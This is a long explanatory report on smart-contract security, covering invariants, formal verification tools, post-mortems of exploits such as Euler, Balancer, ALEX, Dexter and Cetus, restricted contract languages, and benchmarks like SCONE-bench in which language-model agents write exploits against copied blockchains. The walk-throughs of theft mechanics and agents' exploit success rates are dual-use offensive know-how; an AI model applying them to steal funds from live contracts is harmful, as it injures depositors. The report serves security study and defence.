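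Suppose `withdraw` rounds up. With 3 tokens and 2 shares in the vault, someone who redeems one share gets 2 tokens instead of 1.5, and the remaining share falls in value from 1.5 tokens to 1. A developer might dismiss this loss as harmless because it is only half of the smallest unit of a token.

Even the correct vault allows a theft, which auditors call a first-depositor attack. An attacker makes the first deposit, 1 token, and gets 1 share. They then call `earn` with 10,000 tokens, so A is 10,001 and S is 1. The next user deposits 10,000 tokens and gets 10,000 × 1 / 10,001 shares, which rounds down to zero. The attacker redeems their share for all 20,001 tokens. All three rules hold throughout, since the attacker owns every share. The specification needs a fourth rule, that someone who deposits and withdraws at once gets back nearly everything.

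### How the tools check it

Most tools use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. The tool translates the contract into formulas, and the solver searches for a state, a caller and an amount such that the rules hold before a call and fail after it. Any such values are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exist, it has proved the rules.

Solidity's compiler includes a tool of this kind, SMTChecker. Programmers write the rules into the contract as `assert` lines, and the tool assumes the conditions in `require` lines hold. It can check each function separately with a limited number of passes through each loop, or try to infer invariants that cover any number of transactions. Developers don't have to learn a new language, but Solidity has no expression for the sum of everyone's shares, so the first rule needs an extra variable in the contract.

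In the Certora Prover's rule language, the extra variable is called a ghost and exists only in the proof. For the vault, the author writes a hook that runs whenever the code changes a user's shares and adds the difference to the ghost. The author then writes a rule that the ghost equals S. The Prover checks every function from every state that satisfies the rule, including states the contract can never reach. It can therefore report false alarms, and the author has to add rules that exclude those states.

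Symbolic testing tools such as Halmos, from the investment firm a16z, and Kontrol, from Runtime Verification, reuse the tests developers have written in Solidity. They run `withdraw` with k unknown rather than with a specific value such as 7. At the `require` line the run splits into two branches, one for k up to the caller's shares and one for larger k, and the tool records the condition for each. At the end, a solver looks for a k that satisfies a branch's conditions but fails the test. Each additional condition in the code can double the number of branches.

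KEVM, a 2018 project by Hildenbrandt and colleagues, defines every EVM instruction as a mathematical rule. The rule for `ADD` replaces the top two numbers in working memory with their sum modulo 2²⁵⁶ and charges 3 gas. Proofs over these rules concern the compiled code that nodes run, so they also catch errors the compiler introduces. *Formal and Executable Semantics of the Ethereum Virtual Machine in Dafny* (2023) does the same in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, and *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) extends such proofs to the exact gas a contract uses.

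Each method involves simplifications. Certora's *Formal Verification Report AAVE Token V3* states that the team modified the token's code for the proof and that the tool would miss any violation that needs a loop to run more than twice. A RareSkills tutorial on verifying a wrapped-ether token checks that the contract's ether covers the token supply but skips the rule that the supply covers all balances, because the code stores balances in an unusual way to save gas. Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) adds that a solver may run out of time and give no guarantee, especially when the code multiplies and divides unknown numbers.

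### The Ethereum 2.0 deposit contract

When Ethereum moved to proof of stake, validators paid their stakes into a single contract. The contract has to compute a root, one hash (a short digital fingerprint) that commits to the whole list of deposits. Hashing the deposits in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on for 32 levels could take billions of steps. The contract instead stores one hash per level and needs only a few dozen.

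Park, Zhang and Rosu, in *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* (2020), proved that the short method always gives the same root as the obvious one, then used KEVM to prove that the compiled contract follows the short method. They found several serious bugs, some of them in the compiler for Vyper, the language the contract was then written in. Only the first stage was a proof about pseudocode, although Trail of Bits uses the project as an example of a proof that doesn't cover the real program. *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (2021), which checks the algorithm independently, confirms that the earlier analysis covered the bytecode.

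The deposit contract suits formal verification because its intent can be stated in one sentence. Its fast method must give the same result as a slow method that defines the right answer. Lenders and exchanges have no such reference program, so their developers have to think of the rules themselves.

### An equation that held for years until a prover broke it

MakerDAO, the project behind the lender Maker, issues the dollar token DAI to people who borrow against collateral. Its developers had unusually thorough proofs. DappHub's *k-dss* specifies when each function of each contract succeeds or fails and what it changes, and checks these claims against the formal semantics of the EVM. MakerDAO's *Formal Verification* lists the DAI token, the auctions and the emergency shutdown among the completed parts.

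Maker's best-known invariant was the "fundamental equation of DAI":

all DAI in existence = all borrowers' debts + unbacked debt.

Updating every loan as interest accrues would cost too much gas, so for each type of collateral the contract stores a normalised debt N and a rate r that grows with interest. The current debt is N × r. After two years at 5%, r is 1.1025, so borrowing 110.25 DAI then adds 100 to N.

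Barry and Kirstein, in *When Invariants Aren't*, describe what happened when Maker's developers gave this equation to the Certora Prover. It reported that `init`, the function that sets r to 1 for a new type of collateral, could break the equation. `init` checks that r is zero, to make sure that nobody has set up this type before. But another function, `fold`, which adjusts r, could bring it back down to zero while N was still 100:

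| | N | r | Borrowers' debt | DAI in existence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the loan | 100 | 1.1025 | 110.25 | 110.25 |
| After `fold` lowers r to zero | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a second `init` | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The Prover had found only the last step, starting from a state with r = 0 and N above zero. People who knew the code then worked out how the contract could reach that state. No money was at risk, because only Maker's governance and contracts it trusted could call these functions. Still, the developers had known the equation since 2018 and believed it could be proved. By May 2022 the token had a market value of about 6.5 billion dollars. Barry and Kirstein describe the earlier proofs as function-level, and such proofs can all be correct while a rule that spans several functions fails.

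Trail of Bits, which sells the competing method of fuzzing, then wrote the equation as a test for its own tool, Echidna. A fuzzer runs long random sequences of transactions and checks after each one that the contract's rules, or invariants, still hold. Echidna found a violation of the equation in under a minute on a laptop. Within minutes, it also rediscovered a bug that Certora had found in the lender Compound, where the code read only 8 bits of a 16-bit list and so ignored some of a borrower's collateral. The comparison favours fuzzing somewhat, since Trail of Bits already knew which rules would fail, and a fuzzer that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists. But the results support the firm's claim that writing good invariants is 80% of the work and the choice of tool comes second.

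Few developers do that work. Trail of Bits' *The call for invariant-driven development* (2025) says software engineers "still barely use invariants", although security reviewers rely on them. The lender Maple is an exception. Its *Invariants* lists the rules that a fuzzer checks after every random action, and monitoring software re-checks most of them on the live contracts in every block.

### Euler: a written rule that nobody tested

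On 13 March 2023 an attacker took about $197 million from the lender Euler. Stephens, chief executive of the security firm Veridise, explains that all but one of the functions that moved a user's funds ended by checking that the user's collateral still covered their debt. The exception, `donateToReserves`, let users give some of their collateral to Euler's reserves.

Giving money away seems harmless, but Euler also let people borrow against their own deposits, up to a debt of 95% of the collateral. And it sold the collateral of failing borrowers at a discount, which grew to 20% as the borrower's position got worse. In a simplified version, the attacker controls two accounts and deposits 10 in the first:

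| | Collateral | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First account, after borrowing against its own deposit | 200 | 190 |
| First account, after donating 100 | 100 | 190 |
| Second account, after liquidating the first | 100 | 80 |
| First account, afterwards | 0 | 110 |

The second account can repay its debt from its collateral and withdraw 20, twice the original deposit. Nobody will repay the remaining 110.

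Euler had hired several auditors, and Euler Finance's *Audits* lists Certora among them. Euler added `donateToReserves` later, in an upgrade. According to CryptoPotato, the auditing firm Omniscia says that the function was outside the scope of its audits and that another firm had reviewed and passed it. Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that this other firm, Sherlock, accepted responsibility. The flaw stayed live for eight months despite a $1 million bug bounty.

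Euler had written down an invariant that would have caught the bug. *Euler Incident POC* (anajuliabit, 2023) quotes the rule from a document in Euler's code repository: no action should leave an account with more risk-adjusted debt than assets. The repository's tests did not check this rule. anajuliabit wrote the missing test, and it fails because of `donateToReserves`. Stephens reports that a simpler check, which looks for any function that changes a balance without calling the solvency test, flags only `donateToReserves`.

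Both checks need someone to supply the rule, because a general-purpose tool has no built-in requirement that Euler's accounts stay solvent. Stephens and anajuliabit also wrote their checks after the attack, when it was clear which rule mattered, although Euler had already written that rule down, which counts in their favour.

Within three weeks, the attacker returned the money, which Euler Finance values at about 240 million dollars. Euler spent roughly 4 million dollars on security for its second version. Euler Finance's *Securing Euler* reports that Certora proved a central invariant, that a user's health should change only if their balances or the prices of their assets do. Read literally, this invariant would not have ruled out the 2023 attack, because a donation changes the donor's balance, but the older rule against insolvency would have.

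### Balancer: rules that were proved but too weak

Balancer's flaw was harder to state as a rule. Its stable pools hold tokens that trade at close to a known rate, and they convert each amount at that rate before calculating a price. The conversion always rounded down. When a trader specifies how many tokens to take out, rounding that amount down makes the pool charge too little.

Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of OpenZeppelin, give typical numbers from the attack. A trader takes 17 of the smallest units of a token with a rate of about 1.058. The pool should count this as 17.99 but counts 17, an undercharge of about 5.5%. For 17 whole tokens the same truncation is far too small to matter. The attacker therefore needed a nearly empty pool, and on 3 November 2025 got one as follows:

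1. Within a single batch of trades, sell the pool's own share tokens to it in exchange for nearly all its other tokens. Balancer let traders owe tokens until the end of a batch, so the attacker did not need to own any shares.
2. Repeat a group of three trades many times: bring one balance down to about 18 units, take 17 of them at the truncated price, then restore the balances. Each round lowers the value of the shares a little.
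3. Buy back the shares at the reduced price, settle the debt and keep the difference.

BlockSec's *Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the losses at over 125 million dollars, including losses from copies of Balancer's code on other networks. About 45 million dollars of the total was reportedly recovered.

Four firms had reviewed parts of Balancer's code. OpenZeppelin's auditors had seen the rounding in 2021, when a comment beside it said that it caused no error unless someone replaced the function that supplied the scaling factors. New pools replaced that function later the same year, after the first audit and outside the scope of the second. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) says that the firm flagged the same rounding problem in a related type of pool in October 2021, but could not tell whether it was exploitable and marked its severity "undetermined".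 In September 2022 the firm reviewed the pools that attackers later drained, but the mathematical library was out of scope.

Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the company's own 2022 review proved that users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody can create shares without adding assets to the pool. These are close to the first two rules of the vault above. Certora now names two rules that would have exposed the flaw: swapping one token for another and back must never give the trader more than they started with, and no operation may lower the value of a share. The rule about share value is also the vault's third rule, so a plausible invariant did exist.

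Checking it would have been harder for Balancer than for the vault, which needs only one division per function. Balancer's formula for stable pools involves long chains of multiplication and division, which solvers handle badly. Certora made the 2022 proofs manageable by simplifying these calculations, which it admits can hide small rounding errors. Even for Balancer's third version, which rounding errors did not affect, the company proved the swap rule only on simplified pools and relied on tests where the arithmetic was too complex. Fuzzing might have been more practical, as Echidna had found similar rounding problems in Balancer in April 2021. But a fuzzer would have had to try a nearly empty pool, and the test would have had to count a loss of one unit as a failure.

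### How many attacks tools would have stopped

*Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos et al., 2023) tested five automated tools against 127 attacks that had cost 2.3 billion dollars. The tools could have prevented 8% of the attacks, worth 149 million dollars, and all of these were reentrancy attacks. *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (Zhang et al., 2023) studied 516 vulnerabilities from 2021 and 2022. It found that about 80% of the exploitable bugs were of kinds that existing tools could not recognise, mostly because recognising them requires knowing what the contract is for.

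The 8% is a fair estimate of how much protection a project gets from running standard tools without writing any rules of its own. These tools mostly look for patterns that are wrong in any contract, such as sending funds before updating a balance. Qian and colleagues reviewed 42 detection techniques and found that most analyse one contract at a time, so they miss many failures that arise between contracts. These figures do not measure what formal verification can do with a good specification.

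### Specifications written by language models

If writing the rules is most of the work, language models might reduce the effort. *FLAMES* (2025) fine-tunes models to write invariants for contracts. A model trained on many lending contracts could plausibly suggest that every withdrawal needs a solvency check. It is less clear how it could generate a rule that only one project intends.

Others ask a language model to judge the contract itself, as *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025) does. *Neuroforger* (2026) describes recent models as rather good at predicting whether a rule stated in plain English holds. Even a confident prediction is not a proof, so *Neuroforger* has models produce violation witnesses, which are concrete cases where a rule fails. Software can certify these witnesses and reject false ones.

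A mistaken specification is harder to detect. *VerusEval* (2026), which studies specifications that models write for Rust programs, points out that the verifier compares the program with the specification, but nothing compares the specification with what people wanted. A specification can pass even if it leaves out a requirement or its conditions can never occur. For example, a model could write that a caller who redeems more shares than exist receives at most their share. The rule sounds sensible, but it is true of any vault that rejects such calls, including one that overpays every other caller.

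*VerusEval* therefore tests each specification on pre-validated examples of correct and incorrect behaviour. An example in which the contract pays 2 tokens for a share worth 1.5 would expose the empty rule. This works only for cases somebody thought to include, and the Balancer attack depended on a trade of 17 units against a balance of 18.

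## Do languages with less expressive power prevent exploits?

Proofs about Solidity contracts take so much work partly because the language sets few limits on what a programmer can write. Some designers have therefore built contract languages with fewer features. In a decidable language, software can always work out certain things about a program without running it, such as whether it stops and how much a call can cost.

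### What the restriction gains when gas already stops every run

Solidity is Turing complete, meaning that programmers can express any computation in it. For languages like this, no tool can tell in every case whether a program will stop. Stacks' *Understanding Clarity's Decidability*, part of the documentation for a contract network tied to Bitcoin, retells a short proof. Suppose a program H could always tell. Someone could then write a program P that runs H on P, loops for ever if H predicts that P will stop, and stops if H predicts that P will loop. H is wrong about P either way, so H cannot exist. Similar arguments rule out a general test for most other questions about a program's behaviour, including whether a contract can ever pay the wrong person. People can still prove things about particular contracts.

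A language avoids this problem if it bans recursion (functions that call themselves) and requires every loop to have a fixed limit. Every program then stops, and a tool can add up the cost of the most expensive path through it.

On Ethereum, however, every run already stops, at the latest when it runs out of gas. With a fixed gas limit, anyone could in principle learn everything a call might do by trying every input. But a single 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a decidable language still has a practical advantage because tools can analyse more of the code before deployment. When Certora verified Aave's token, its tool followed each loop for at most two passes. If the language makes the programmer declare that a list has at most ten entries, a tool can follow all ten passes. Following every pass can still be too slow, since a loop with one condition in its body has 2¹⁰⁰ paths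 after a hundred passes.

The guarantee also covers only one call at a time. Contracts store data between calls, so a long series of transactions can perform a computation that no single call could. Exposing the flaw in Maker's equation took several calls in a particular order, and a decidable language would not have prevented it.

Gas limits also cause failures. Stacks gives the example of GovernMental, an Ethereum contract that had to clear a table before making a payout. The table grew until clearing it took more gas than a block allowed, so the payout failed.

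### Clarity

Clarity is the contract language of the Stacks network. Its code can loop over a list only if the programmer has declared the list's maximum length, and it cannot loop over a map, the kind of table that usually holds balances. A Clarity version of GovernMental would have to let users collect their shares one at a time.

Several of Clarity's other protections have little to do with decidability. Hiro, a company that makes tools for Stacks developers, says Clarity can detect reentrancy and abort the transaction because the language is decidable. But detecting reentrancy only requires checking whether a call has come back to code that is still running, which a lock in a Solidity contract also does, though a Solidity programmer can forget the lock. According to Stacks, Clarity also aborts transactions when arithmetic overflows, and it keeps the table of who owns each token. A developer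 who uses these built-in tokens doesn't write balance-updating code like the vault's `transfer` function, which doubled a user's shares.

Nodes run Clarity code as the programmer wrote it, without a compiler. Kurhan points out in *Building on Bitcoin* that this makes auditing easier, because auditors read exactly what the network executes. Running the source directly also rules out compiler bugs like those researchers found while verifying Ethereum's deposit contract.

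Users can attach post-conditions to a transaction, such as "at most 100 of my tokens may leave my account", and the network undoes the transaction if it breaks one. Since the fourth version of the language, a contract can set similar limits on itself. This is a shortened example from Stacks' *Contract post conditions*:

```clarity
(as-contract?
  ((with-ft .sbtc-token "sbtc-token" amount))
  (try! (contract-call? .sbtc-token
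    transfer amount current-contract recipient none)))
```

`as-contract?` runs the code inside it with the contract's own authority, which the contract needs in order to spend its tokens. The `with-ft` line allows at most `amount` of one token to leave. If the token's code tries to move any of the contract's other assets, the whole expression fails.

### Zest and ALEX

On 11 April 2024 an attacker took 324,000 STX, the currency of Stacks, from Zest, a lender that had just launched. IBTimes' *Over $2.4M Lost Last Week To Crypto Security Incidents* (2024) values this at about $897,000. Behnke (2024) explains that the attacker inflated the value of their collateral to borrow much more than it justified. Zest covered the loss from its own treasury, according to ChainCatcher's *Zest Protocol* (2024).

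ALEX, an exchange on Stacks, lost more on 6 June 2025. It let anyone list a new token, so it needed some assurance that a stranger's token contract was harmless. Stacks Foundation's *Statement Regarding ALEX Incident on June 6th, 2025* (2025) explains that ALEX relied on a function that shows whether a block includes a transaction, but not whether the transaction succeeded. Blocks can include failed transactions, so the attacker could apparently use one as evidence that a contract was harmless.

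Halborn's *Explained the ALEX protocol hack June 2025* describes how the attacker created a fake token with a malicious `transfer` function, opened a pool for it and got ALEX to approve it. During a trade, ALEX's contract called that function inside `as-contract`, an older form of the expression above that did not limit which assets could leave. The fake token's code therefore ran with the vault's authority and could take the vault's other tokens. ALEX put its losses at $8.3 million, but Halborn says ALEX's list left out some of the stolen tokens and puts the total at $16.18 million.

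ALEX blamed a limitation of Stacks, and the Stacks Foundation blamed ALEX's contract. The Foundation is right that the function worked as documented and that other exchanges on the network had avoided the problem. But the language also made it difficult to list tokens safely, because a contract had no direct way to check another contract's code. *Clarity 4 Proposal* added a function that returns a hash of that code, so an exchange can check whether a new token matches an approved template. Clarity 4 became active in November 2025, according to ChainCatcher's *Stacks network activates Clarity 4 smart contract language* (2025). If ALEX had been able to limit `as-contract` to the token being traded, the fake token could not have taken the other tokens.

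Halborn says the exploited code was outside the scope of the audits, but ALEX says, in an account reposted by LunarCrush, that the firm CoinFabrik had reviewed the listing feature and the transaction check in February 2025.

Zest's second version shows which mistakes remain easy to make in Clarity. *Zest Protocol v2 Security Review* (Apostolov, Barbatei and Silverologist, 2025) reports that an attacker could drain the vault by inflating its shares with a flash loan, that a calculation rounded in the wrong direction, and that an attacker could steal tokens by manipulating the share price. The simple vault in the previous section had similar rounding and share-price flaws.

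### Scilla

Sergey, Kumar and Hobor (2018), in *Scilla*, proposed a language that separates a contract's calculations from its communication with other contracts. Sergey and other co-authors published a fuller version in 2019, and Scilla became the contract language of the Zilliqa network. A withdrawal function, which Scilla calls a transition, looks roughly like this:

```
transition Withdraw()
  bal_opt <- balances[_sender];
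  match bal_opt with
  | Some bal =>
    delete balances[_sender];
    msg = {_tag : "Paid"; _recipient : _sender; _amount : bal};
    msgs = one_msg msg;
    send msgs
  | None =>
  end
end
```

The arrow `<-` reads the contract's stored records and `delete` changes them. The lines with `=` are pure computation and can't read or change anything stored. `send` only queues a message, which goes out after the transition finishes. Even if the programmer had put `delete` after `send`, as in The DAO, the balance would be gone by the time the recipient's code ran. The drawback is that a contract cannot call another one, wait for the answer and carry on. It has to finish, then receive the answer as a separate message, and its records may have changed in between.

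Scilla allows only structural recursion, in which a function that processes a list can call itself only on the rest of the list. This guarantees that the recursion ends, but the gas it uses still grows with the list. A payout like GovernMental's could therefore still need more gas than a block allows.

The 2018 paper also proves safety and liveness properties of a contract by translating it into Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness means that something good eventually happens. A depositor needs both, because a vault that never pays anyone is safe from thieves but doesn't return the deposit.

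### Michelson is typed but not decidable

Michelson, the contract language of the Tezos network, often appears on lists of decidable languages, but it does not belong there. Tezos' *Michelson* calls it "Turing-complete". Its instructions work on a stack, a pile of values from which each instruction takes its inputs and on which it leaves its result. `ADD`, for example, takes the top two numbers and leaves their sum. Every instruction has a type that describes the stack before and after it. uithub hosts an early copy of the language's specification, which gives this rule for a general loop:

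LOOP body :: bool : 'A → 'A, provided that body :: 'A → bool : 'A

The colon separates the top of the stack from the rest, and 'A stands for whatever the rest contains. `LOOP` takes a true-or-false value off the top. If it is true, the body runs, and must leave the rest of the stack with the same types as before and a new true-or-false value on top. The type check therefore ensures that no pass through the loop finds a missing value or one of the wrong type. It does not ensure that the value on top ever becomes false. The program

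```
PUSH bool True ; LOOP { PUSH bool True }
```

passes the check and runs until it has used up its gas. Michelson also has `ITER`, which runs once for each element of a collection, but programmers are free to use either.

Michelson is easier to verify than many languages for a different reason, its precise definition. *Making Tezos smart contracts more reliable with Coq* (Bernardo, Cauderlier and colleagues, 2021) describes Mi-Cho-Coq, which defines Michelson in Coq and includes a calculator for weakest preconditions. Given a program and a desired result, the calculator works backwards to the condition that the inputs must satisfy. For example, if the program is `ADD` and the result must be below 10, the inputs x and y must satisfy x + y < 10. Verifiers can then prove statements about numbers and records without following each movement on the stack.

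### Dexter: what the proof had covered

The company camlCase released Dexter, a constant-product exchange on Tezos, on 30 September 2020. Nomadic Labs, a company that develops Tezos, had used Mi-Cho-Coq to prove that the code met its specification. For every input to each of the 11 functions, the specification gave the new contents of the contract's records and the transfers the contract should request. Nomadic spent two person-weeks writing the formal specification and helping with the informal one, and four on the proof.

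This work found functions that lacked checks the specification required, and others that accepted an order at the exact moment of its deadline, when it should already have expired. It also found that when a user sold tokens, the contract took them before paying, although the specification said to pay first. Another contract that relied on being paid first could have tried to spend tokens it no longer had.

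Nomadic also listed three things its proof did not cover: whether the specification itself made sense, what happened when Dexter's requests reached other contracts, and what could happen over a series of calls. Mi-Cho-Coq modelled only a single contract call.

In February 2021, while checking how a planned Tezos upgrade would affect existing contracts, Nomadic Labs found that anyone could take Dexter's funds. The flaw was in `tokenToXtz`, which sells tokens for tez, the currency of Tezos. The caller names the owner of the tokens and the address to receive the tez. Dexter then requests two transfers, the tez to that address and the tokens from the owner to Dexter. Nomadic Labs' *A technical description of the Dexter flaw* (2021) explains that the caller could name Dexter itself as the owner.

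Suppose the pool has 1,000 tez and 1,000 tokens, and ignore fees. An attacker asks to sell 1,000 tokens, with Dexter as the owner and their own address as the recipient. The exchange formula gives 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 500 tez. The token contract moves 1,000 tokens from Dexter to Dexter, which it allows because accounts can always spend their own tokens. The attacker receives half the tez in the pool without giving up any tokens.

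Before any thief noticed the bug, a group used it to remove the money and returned it to its owners. Nomadic Labs' *Dexter Flaw Discovered; Funds are Safe* (2021) attributes the failure to the specification, which let the caller name any owner. That is correct, but the limits on what Mi-Cho-Coq could express also mattered. Nomadic had wanted to prove that after a sale "Dexter indeed gets the sold tokens", but could not because the tool did not model calls between contracts. This statement is false when Dexter is the seller, so trying to prove it would probably have exposed the flaw.

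The second version, Dexter2, got more thorough proofs. *Formalising Decentralised Exchanges in Coq* (Nielsen, Annenkov and Spitters, 2022) models Dexter2's interactions with other contracts, and describes this as the first such work on a DeFi contract in a proof assistant of this kind. Runtime Verification's *Dexter 2’s Formal Verification* describes separate proofs about the low-level code.

### Cetus: a safer language without decidability

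The exchange Cetus lost 223 million dollars on Sui, a network that uses the language Move. Move has types for assets that a program cannot copy or discard by accident, and its ordinary arithmetic aborts on overflow. It is Turing complete and relies on gas to stop programs that would otherwise run forever.

Cetus lost its money through an operation that these protections do not cover. Its code multiplied large numbers by 2⁶⁴ with a left shift, which moves every binary digit 64 places to the left and drops any that no longer fit, without raising an error. A library function, `checked_shlw`, was supposed to reject numbers that were too large, but its limit was too high. In a smaller example, numbers have 8 binary digits, so they go up to 255, and a shift of 2 places multiplies them by 4. The function should reject any number from 64 upwards, but the faulty version rejects only numbers above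 192. It accepts 65, and because 65 × 4 = 260 does not fit, the result is 260 − 256 = 4.

The correct limit was 2¹⁹², but the function used one just below 2²⁵⁶, the largest size possible. ChainCatcher reproduces the repair, which corrects the limit and changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". Cetus used the function's result to calculate how many tokens a depositor owed, so an attacker could get an enormous share of a pool for almost nothing and then withdraw other people's money. MoveJay's *Inside The $223M Cetus Exploit* reports that about $60 million went to Ethereum, while about $162 million remained frozen on Sui.

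Dedaub explains that auditors had caught a related problem in an earlier version of the code, for the network Aptos. That version shifted numbers without checking them, and the developers added a working check. The bug appeared in `checked_shlw` when they moved the code to Sui a couple of months later. Two audits of the Sui version missed it, and a third, in April 2025, found nothing serious.

A ban on unlimited loops would not have helped, since the faulty check does not need one. The rule for the check is short, though. Any number the function accepts must give less than 2²⁵⁶ when multiplied by 2⁶⁴. If somebody had used a solver to test this rule, it would probably have found a counterexample quickly in any of these languages.

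### Which flaws each language affects

The table compares each language with ordinary Solidity. The comparisons are judgements based on the languages' rules and the cases above. "Easier to find" applies only if someone has written down the right rule and tried to prove it.

| Flaw | Clarity | Scilla | Michelson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reentrancy as in The DAO | Ruled out: the transaction aborts | Ruled out: messages leave at the end | Ruled out: transfers leave at the end |
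| A payout that outgrows the gas limit | Ruled out: code cannot loop over a growing table | Easier to find | Untouched |
| Overflow in built-in arithmetic | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Overflow in a hand-written library, as at Cetus | Untouched | Easier to find | Easier to find |
| A missing check on who may call a function | Untouched | Easier to find | Easier to find |
| Rounding in the wrong direction | Untouched | Easier to find | Easier to find |
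| A hostile token, as at ALEX | Limits available since version 4 | Untouched | Untouched |
| False prices and borrowed votes | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Stolen keys and forged messages | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

Queued transfers don't remove every problem with the order of calls. Trail of Bits found exploitable flaws in how early versions of Dexter communicated with other contracts, and according to Nomadic, Mi-Cho-Coq could not have detected such flaws.

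The flaws that a language rules out have also been among those causing smaller losses. Reentrancy caused only about 3% of the losses in Beyer's count.

### What developers give up

Halborn notes in *Clarity programming language security benefits and challenges* that the lack of loops and recursion makes some computations harder to write, and that programmers used to Solidity must learn different habits. Calls between contracts are also less flexible. cocoa007's *Zest Protocol borrow-helper-v2-1-7* reviews a contract that lists ten token addresses in its code, so supporting another token means deploying a new version. The reviewer considers this an acceptable trade-off. Accepting token contracts that strangers supply, as ALEX did, brings back much of the risk that the fixed list avoids.

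Choosing one of these languages usually means choosing its network too. A contract on Stacks can't call Ethereum's exchanges and lenders within one transaction, so its developers lose most of the services they might have built on. Kurhan describes Zest, which launched in 2024, as the first lender on Stacks, and Ethereum had had lenders for years by then. People have proposed decidable subsets of Solidity that would avoid this problem, but Stacks reports that there is no agreement on which to use and that few people use any of them. Zest and ALEX lost far less than Cetus or Balancer, but Stacks also holds much less money than Ethereum, so the totals don't show that Clarity is safer.

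Running source code without a compiler also makes a language harder to change. Solidity's developers can add a feature by releasing a new compiler, but adding a Clarity function changes what every node must do. Stacks Foundation's *SIP-033 Update* (2025) describes the process for Clarity 4, which needed a vote with at least 80% support and then a hard fork. In the forum thread *Suspected Bug*, a developer reports that their new Clarity 4 contracts passed every check at deployment but failed when they ran, apparently because they called contracts written in an older version. The developer had already paid to deploy them, and the correction had to wait for the next network upgrade.

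## How well do programs and AI agents find exploits on their own?

Once a smart contract is live, anyone can search its code for flaws, and software now does a growing share of this work. When researchers reworked the 2020 bZx attacks, a solver chose only the amounts and people did the rest. Later programs also search for which contracts to call and in what order.

### Solvers, fuzzers and copying bots

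In 2021 Liyi Zhou, Kaihua Qin and colleagues published DeFiPoser, which combines two methods. The first looks for profitable loops of trades. For example, if 1 ETH buys 2 units of token A, each A buys 3 units of token B and each B buys 0.18 ETH, the loop turns 1 ETH into 2 × 3 × 0.18 = 1.08 ETH. DeFiPoser gives each trade a weight of minus the logarithm of its rate, so a loop is profitable if its weights add up to less than zero. Standard algorithms can find such loops quickly.

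The second method also covers services other than exchanges. It represents 96 possible actions as formulas, and a solver looks for amounts that would leave the trader with more than they started with. The method rediscovered one of the bZx attacks, which had been possible for 69 days.

Writing formulas by hand for every contract takes a lot of work, so FlashSyn instead runs each function on many inputs and fits an approximate curve to the results. It then uses the curves to search for a profitable sequence of function calls and tries that sequence on the real code. If the profit is smaller than predicted, it adds the new result to its data and fits the curves again. It produced working attacks in 16 of 18 test cases.

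ItyFuzz, a fuzzer that Shou, Tan and Sen published in 2023, needs no equations because it tries random calls. An ordinary fuzzer that changes the fifth call in a sequence has to replay the first four. ItyFuzz saves the contract's state after each promising call and continues from there, so it is fast enough to use on live contracts.

Copying bots imitate other people's transactions instead of looking for flaws. A transaction normally waits in public view until a block producer includes it in a block. While it waits, a bot can run it on a private copy of the ledger, replacing the sender's address with the bot's own. If the altered version makes money, the bot sends it with a higher fee so that it executes first. Qin and another group of colleagues estimated that a bot of this kind, which also rewrote any contracts the sender had used, could have made 149 million dollars on Ethereum in the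 year to July 2022 by copying both traders and attackers. Attackers can avoid these bots by sending their transactions privately to a block producer.

Unlike these programs, a language model can guess what a contract is for from its code, function names and comments. In 2025, Gervais and Zhou built an agent that has a language model write an attack, run it on a copy of the blockchain, read the result and try again. It succeeded on 17 of 27 contracts from an existing test set, at a cost of $0.01 to $3.59 per run. Including those on nine other contracts, its attacks were worth $9.33 million in simulation, $8.59 million of it from a single contract.

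### SCONE-bench

Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran a much larger test in December 2025, in a project with the AI company Anthropic. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, has 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. They took the contracts from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of reproduced attacks, and left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deception.

For each contract, the researchers copied the blockchain as it stood at a chosen block. The agent received the contract's source code and balances, plus 1,000,000 units of the network's currency, and had an hour to write and test an attack. It passed if its own balance ended at least 0.1 units higher, a threshold meant to exclude trivial arbitrage.

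Ten models had eight attempts at each contract, and at least one model succeeded on 207 of the 405, or 51%. In simulation, the successful exploits took $550.1 million. But most of the real attacks on these contracts happened before the models' training data ended, so a model might have read an account of the attack it was supposed to discover.

The researchers therefore looked separately at 34 contracts attacked after that date, which they set at March 2025 for most models and June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for $4.6 million. Two contracts made up 92% of that sum, and the other 17 averaged about $22,000 each.

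The researchers also report that the takings on the 2025 contracts doubled every 1.3 months as new models came out. They measure money because two agents can exploit the same flaw and take very different amounts. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking many contracts that shared the flaw. That is a fair reason to count dollars, but the trend then depends on very few cases. Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million in all, so its other 12 successes brought in about $200,000. The share of contracts exploited is less sensitive to one lucrative target, and it also rose quickly, from 2% to 56% in a year.

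Xiao and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. The agents were told which contract to attack, while real attackers first have to find it among millions. The figure also combines the results of three models, with eight attempts each.

### Whether searching new contracts pays

To test agents without that advantage, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on contracts with no known flaw. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on BNB Smart Chain in six months and kept the 2,849 tokens that had published source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available for trading. Both agents found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation.

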